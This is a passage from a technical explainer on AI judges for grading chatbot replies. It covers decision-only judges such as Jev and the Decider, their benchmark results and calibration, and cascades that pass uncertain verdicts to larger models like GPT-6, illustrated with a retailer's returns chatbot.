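Prompted judges need upkeep too, but it can be as simple as rewriting the prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this on German–English shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After they deliberately shifted the mix of ratings, automatically revising the prompts of two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and an open Gemma 4 model, restored performance. No revision method or schedule was best in every setting. The judges also received reliable human ratings immediately, which a real shop rarely has.

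Retraining also means a specialised judge must make more judgments to break even, since the savings have to cover the cost of every round. After each round, the retailer should rescore a sample of the old chatbot's replies with the new judge, so that a change of judge doesn't look like a change in the chatbot.

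## Decision-only judges and passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A single-criterion classifier is fast but can answer only one question, while a rubric judge accepts new questions but usually writes out its reasoning first, which makes it slower. In autumn 2026, several developers released models that accept new questions and skip the written reasoning. The user sends the text to judge, a question and a list of allowed answers, and the model returns only a probability for each answer.

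### Jev and the Decider

The first of these decision-only judges was Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe opened to early users in mid-September 2026. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* uses the term "state" for the material that the user sends. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes three main types of question: Choice, which picks from named options; Score, which rates the text against a rubric; and Noul, which returns the probability that a statement is true. One request can contain several questions, which Jev evaluates independently and in parallel.

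The retailer could send Jev its returns policy and the chatbot reply that wrongly asks for a receipt, then ask whether the policy supports the reply. If the allowed answers are "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned", Jev might return 0.05, 0.88 and 0.07. The retailer could also ask in the same request whether the reply is polite. MiniCheck, the small trained fact-checker, could answer the question about the policy but would need new training to judge politeness.

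A decision-only judge is therefore limited in what it can output, but not in the subjects it can judge. It can't explain a verdict, quote the sentence that decided it or suggest an answer that isn't on the user's list. TypeSafe's founder claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev can't hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside that list, and it can still choose the wrong answer from it.

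TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes that the company hasn't published Jev's size, training recipe or training data. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that Jev was trained on some public test questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested version 1.13, and TypeSafe has since released version 1.14.

Perplexity, the AI search company, offers a more open alternative called the Decider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes version 1.1 as a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which makes it larger than most of the specialised judges described so far. Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. About 530,000 of the 626,000 training examples come from the tasksource collection, and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the synthetic examples.

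Perplexity also hosts version 1.1 for $0.02 per million input tokens, compared with $0.042 for Jev, and neither company charges for output. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone, November 2026) reports that the newer version 1.3 is 91.6% accurate on 63 classification tasks and costs 61% less than Jev.

### Where Jev matches GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* compared Jev with 16 other judges. The judges chose between answers from RewardBench and JudgeBench, and checked whether a given text supported answers from the HaluEval collection. The general-purpose models returned a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, and most of the reasoning models ran at low effort. The table shows some of the results. Its fees are per 1,000 judgments and come from a panel of 120 test items.

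| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | $0.044 |
| Decider 1.1 | 92.6% | 82.6% | 88.0% | |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 92.8% | 74.3% | 87.8% | $3.02–5.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 |
| GPT-6, prompted | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 94.0% | 71.1% | | |
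| PairRM | 65.5% | 54.3% | | |

Over all 4,850 judgments in the three sets, Jev was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 and cost less than half a percent as much. But only 350 of those judgments came from JudgeBench, where Jev was more than 14 points behind, so the average is weak evidence of how accurate Jev is on difficult material.

Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 on tasks where the judge could see the verdict directly in the text, such as checking an answer against evidence or recognising a harmful reply. It was further behind on tasks where the judge has to work something out first: 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Within code, both judges got at least 99% of RewardBench's code-repair pairs right, because the bugs are visible in the text, but Jev was 21 points behind on programming problems that require the judge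 to trace what the code does.

For the retailer, Jev should be good at checking whether a reply contradicts the 30-day return period. It is riskier for checking the refund on an order with two discounts and one returned item, because that takes a calculation.

Bad labels don't explain Jev's weakness on JudgeBench. A reviewer who couldn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts examined 69 pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Jev is also easier than GPT-6 to mislead with a polished wrong answer. On the RM-Bench pairs designed to test this, Jev scored 76.6%, GPT-6 90.1% and Skywork-Reward-V2 70.6%.

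The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 had the second-highest RewardBench score of all 17 judges but scored below Jev on JudgeBench. PairRM, a pairwise encoder from 2023, was barely better than guessing on JudgeBench. Jev can also use a rubric and check an answer against evidence, which neither of the other two can do.

None of the three judges tested on longer replies could reliably detect made-up content without a source. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, on a test where guessing gets 50%.

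### What the Decider's training adds

*JEV-as-a-Judge* also tested 21 open decision-only models on the same judgments. The Decider tied for the highest accuracy, at 89.0%, compared with 88.3% for Jev. Without further training, its starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 83.5% when the researchers read its answer probabilities directly.

However, the published results imply that Qwen3.8-27B scores about 88.4% when it can reason briefly first. The trained Decider therefore scores more than five points higher than the starting model does in a single pass, but less than one point higher than the starting model does when it can reason. On this evidence, the main benefit of the training is cheaper, faster verdicts at about the same accuracy.

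Jev's speed advantage depends on the comparison. Almeida says Jev is 40 to 200 times as fast as language models of similar ability. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev's median response was about 13 times as fast as GPT-6's at low effort and 4 times as fast as GPT-4.1 mini's.

### Confidence and calibration

The probabilities can also show which verdicts need a second look. The judge's confidence is its highest probability, so the reply about the receipt gets the verdict "contradicted" with a confidence of 0.88. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of verdicts with a confidence near 0.8 should be right. AI Engineer gives this as the goal of Jev's training.

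Researchers often measure calibration by sorting verdicts into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 600 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right. It gives another 400 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

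A judge can be badly calibrated and still give its right verdicts higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC. The ranking matters more than calibration for choosing which verdicts to recheck, because the retailer can set the confidence cut-off using labelled examples.

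Ordinary language models can do badly on both measures. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested the probabilities that judges gave to their own choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 was right 72% of the time, but its ECE was 0.217. Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.457, so its wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones.

Jev's confidence is more useful. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev was right on 55% of verdicts with a confidence below 0.6 and on 98% of those with a confidence of 1. The AUROC for its confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench. But on the longer replies without a source it was 0.50, which means confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

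Jev's confidence was also fairly stable when the order of two answers changed. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and only three of those changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of the changed verdicts had a confidence that high.

The researchers tried recalibrating the probabilities with temperature scaling, which makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by one fitted factor. This improved Jev's probabilities on new HaluEval items but made them worse on new items from the other two sets, probably because each fit used only 32 to 64 examples. Jev's probabilities also differed by 0.055 on average between the Choice and Noul forms of the same question, so a cut-off chosen for one form may not suit the other.

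### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a small judge grades every answer. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise a larger judge grades the answer again, and the larger judge's verdict replaces the first one. If k is the share of verdicts that the cascade keeps from the small judge, then:

accuracy = k × (small judge's accuracy on kept cases) + (1 − k) × (large judge's accuracy on passed cases)

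cost = small judge's cost on all cases + large judge's cost on passed cases

Subtracting the accuracy of the large judge alone gives:

gain over the large judge = k × (small judge's accuracy on kept cases − large judge's accuracy on kept cases)

The large judge decides the passed cases whether it works alone or in a cascade, so those cases don't affect the comparison between the two. A cascade can therefore beat its large judge only if the small judge is more accurate than the large one on the cases it keeps.

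With a threshold of 0.9, Jev would keep 3,744 of the 4,850 judgments in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, or 77.2%. It was right on 94.7% of these, and GPT-6 on 94.4%. The other 1,106 would go to GPT-6, which was right on 75.0% of them, compared with 67.7% for Jev. The cascade's overall accuracy would be 0.772 × 94.7% + 0.228 × 75.0%, or 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone.

The cascade costs about $2.50 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $7.60 for GPT-6 alone. At these rates, judging the retailer's 100,000 replies would cost about $250 instead of $760. The cascade passes on 23% of cases but costs 33% as much as GPT-6 alone, because the uncertain cases are more expensive than average for GPT-6 to judge. GPT-6 is cheaper here than in the table because difficult JudgeBench pairs made up a third of the panel used to calculate the table's prices.

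### Passing half the cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues, whose cross-tests exposed the limits of the fine-tuned judges of 2023, also tried to compensate for those limits with a cascade. JudgeLM judged pairs from four test sets, and GPT-4 re-judged the half on which JudgeLM was least confident. Average accuracy was 69.7% for JudgeLM alone, 77.5% for the cascade and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Passing a random half to GPT-4 would give about 74.3%, so choosing cases by confidence added roughly three points.

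Huang and colleagues estimated confidence from how concentrated JudgeLM's token probabilities were compared with those of the same model before judge training. The comparison was meant to identify cases outside that training, but the estimate worked about as well without the comparison. On JudgeLM's own test pairs, the cascade slightly beat GPT-4, at 84.5% against 84.2%. It was 2.8 points behind on Auto-J's pairs and 2.4 points behind on SALAD-Bench, the safety test.

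Passing a fixed half of the cases to the larger model makes the cost predictable but leaves the accuracy of the kept verdicts unknown. If JudgeLM were bad at a new task, the cascade would still keep half of its verdicts.

### A guaranteed rate of human agreement

*Trust or Escalate* works the other way round. The user chooses the minimum rate of agreement with people, and the method decides how many cases to judge. It guarantees that:

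P(verdict agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest disagreement rate that the user will accept. The method chooses its threshold from a sample, which could be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The user chooses δ as well. For one judge, the procedure is:

1. Collect human labels for a few hundred cases and run the judge on them.
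2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the kept verdicts disagree with the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the size of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds α.

Suppose the retailer sets both α and δ to 0.1. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge keeps 120 verdicts, of which 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 8.6%, so this threshold passes. At 0.90, the judge keeps 160 verdicts, of which 12 are wrong. The observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.9%, which is above 10%, so the retailer has to stay at 0.95.

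Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of summaries. They used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds and aimed for 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the cascade reached this target 90.8% of the time, with Mistral and GPT-3.5 supplying more than half the verdicts. Using GPT-4 alone and accepting its verdicts whenever its stated confidence was at least 0.9 reached the target only 42% of the time.

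To meet the guarantee, the cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the pairs. The retailer would have to use people to judge the rest or leave them unjudged. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, so the retailer would have to label new cases for a new chatbot. And it covers only the average, so a judge could meet the target overall while doing badly on one kind of question.

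Better confidence estimates let a cascade keep more cases. Jung and colleagues show the model five choices made by one human annotator, ask it to judge the new pair, and repeat this for five annotators. They then average the five sets of probabilities to get the judge's confidence. This cut GPT-4's ECE on chatbot answers from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.457 to 0.632.

Despite its name, Simulated Annotators seems to improve calibration mostly by averaging several differently prompted judgments, which takes five calls per case. GPT-4's ECE still fell to 0.113 when random choices replaced the simulated annotators' choices.

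### Jev and GPT-6 with a fixed threshold

The 90.2% in the worked example is slightly optimistic, because the researchers compared many thresholds on the same data. In a fairer test, also in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, they chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade used the average probability.

They later ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs with objectively correct answers. One came from PPE Correctness, and the other contained JudgeBench pairs written by Claude. For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold before testing the cascade on the rest. The table shows both experiments.

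| Test | Passed on | Jev | Cascade | GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Both of the above | 31% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| PPE, live, 400 pairs | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench by Claude, live, 170 pairs | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

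In the first experiment, the cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points overall at 41% of its fee. The gain came entirely from RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. Some of the gain may come from wrong labels. Human review of a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs moved the comparison between Jev and GPT-6 by 1.7 points in GPT-6's favour. The safer conclusion is that the cascade matched GPT-6 rather than beat it.

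The live test is the more convincing result. Jev alone was 14 points behind GPT-6, but the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly on both sets. It did so by passing 74% of the pairs to the larger model, so it cut the fee by only a quarter and barely reduced the median response time.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works for one combination of judges can fail for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the larger judge, the same selection method chose 0.7 instead of 0.9. The resulting cascade gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, which was too few to reveal the loss on that benchmark.

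The live test used a stricter rule. For each labelled case, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the large judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if:

average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled cases. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the cascade's advantage, and the rule allows a loss of at most two points. On the labelled PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule gave a threshold of 0.95.

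In simulations with about 100 labels, looking only at the average led to a loss of more than two points about 45% of the time. The stricter rule cut this to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it below 1%. The retailer should therefore label about 100 cases of each type, such as returns and refund calculations, and set a separate threshold for each.

### Other judges in first place

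The researchers also replaced Jev with other judges, still passing uncertain cases to GPT-6. Skywork-Reward-V2 judged a pair itself if its two scores differed by at least 4. This cascade scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench but 6.7 points lower on JudgeBench, so a reward model's choice isn't always reliable when its scores differ widely. PairRM met the accuracy limit only when it passed every pair to GPT-6.

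As the first judge, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within a point of GPT-6 on both benchmarks only by passing more than half of the RewardBench pairs and 92% of the JudgeBench pairs to the larger model. A good first judge needs a low price and confidence scores that tend to be lower when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that the confidence scores of several open decision-only models, including the Decider, separated errors from correct decisions at least as well as Jev's did, but it didn't test those models in cascades.

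### When both judges make the same mistake

A larger judge can't correct an error it also makes. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often this happens, using 5,003 judgments from nine sets of human-rated material, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learners' essays and dialogues. Two sets use yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly use rating scales. The larger judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which their developers sell as fast, cheaper models.

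In 27 comparisons with the prompted judges, Jev was clearly more accurate in four, clearly less accurate in four and not clearly different in the other 19. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The prompted judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev when they judged one criterion at a time.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven rating-scale sets, 84 in all. The three larger judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96%). If the errors were unrelated, about 50% would match by chance, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts matched, compared with about 48% expected by chance.

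These cases limit how much a cascade can gain, because the small judge is confident about them and so keeps them, and passing them on would rarely help. Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds on half of each data set and tested them on the other half. No cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and on six of the nine sets the cascade did worse. Even with the best possible threshold for each set and several ways of running the larger judges, the gain never exceeded 2.7 points.

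The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best of the three larger judges for less than half that judge's cost. Using the developers' more expensive models didn't remove the shared errors, because those models repeated Jev's confident mistakes 94.8% of the time.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges also tended to be stricter than the human raters. On the learners' essays, the human raters gave one of the top two of five levels in 36% of their judgments, while Jev and the larger judges each gave them in at most about 4%. The raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, in which case a more capable model reading the same rubric would make the same mistake.

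The Decider was much closer to the raters on the essays, for reasons Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain. It also did best on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, where it was right 63.1% of the time. But its training data included HelpSteer2 labels, and giving every reply the same score would have been right 60.0% of the time.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The data in *JEV-as-a-Judge* show the same shared errors, although the paper seems more favourable to cascades. Jev had a confidence of 1 on 2,332 judgments and got about 51 of them wrong. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these judgments, so GPT-6 must have repeated about 96% of Jev's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found almost exactly the same figure with other models and tasks. Here too, some of the errors are probably bad labels. Among 240 HaluEval answers, reviewers examined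 26 that both judges had got wrong according to the labels, and found that the evidence didn't support 24 of those labels.

The studies differ mainly in how much the larger judge helps on uncertain cases. When Jev's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 cases that Jev got wrong. On JudgeBench as a whole, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Many of those cases need reasoning that GPT-6 can do and Jev can't. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly tested ratings of quality, where the larger judges were rarely much better than Jev. Sending a case to a larger judge gains little when both judges are about equally likely to be right.

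The studies also use different baselines. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares the cascade with GPT-6 alone. Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with the best single judge for each data set, which could be Jev with another type of question. On one set of dialogue turns, Jev with Score questions did better than every other judge, and a cascade built on Jev with Choice questions scored 7.3 points lower. A cascade can therefore match its larger judge and still do worse than the best single judge.

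Neither study found a large gain over the best judge, so the main reason to use a cascade is to get similar accuracy for less money. A cascade can greatly improve on the small judge alone, as it did on JudgeBench, but only when the larger judge is much better at the cases it receives.

### Using a cascade in practice

The retailer can decide whether a second judgment is worth its price if it knows what a wrong verdict costs:

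pass on if (large judge's chance of being right − small judge's) × cost of a wrong verdict > large judge's fee

Suppose Jev is 80% likely to be right about a reply, GPT-6 is 90% likely to be right, and using GPT-6 costs $0.012. Passing the reply to GPT-6 is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than $0.12. If the two judges tend to make the same errors, the difference in accuracy is smaller and the retailer should pass fewer cases to GPT-6.

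Some companies send the best cases to a second model instead of the uncertain ones. According to AI Engineer, the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes on the top 2,000. TypeSafe, which sells Jev, reports that replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev in the first step cut the cost per 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents. It also reports that, in a test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's included 93.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Although these are the seller's figures, they fit the independent results, because Jev only had to match a cheap model at rough sorting.

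In either arrangement, agreement between the two judges is weak evidence that a confident verdict is right. The retailer should have people check a random sample of the small judge's verdicts on cases it does not pass on. If staff disagree with both judges about the same kind of reply, the retailer should check whether the rubric omits a rule staff follow before paying for a larger model.
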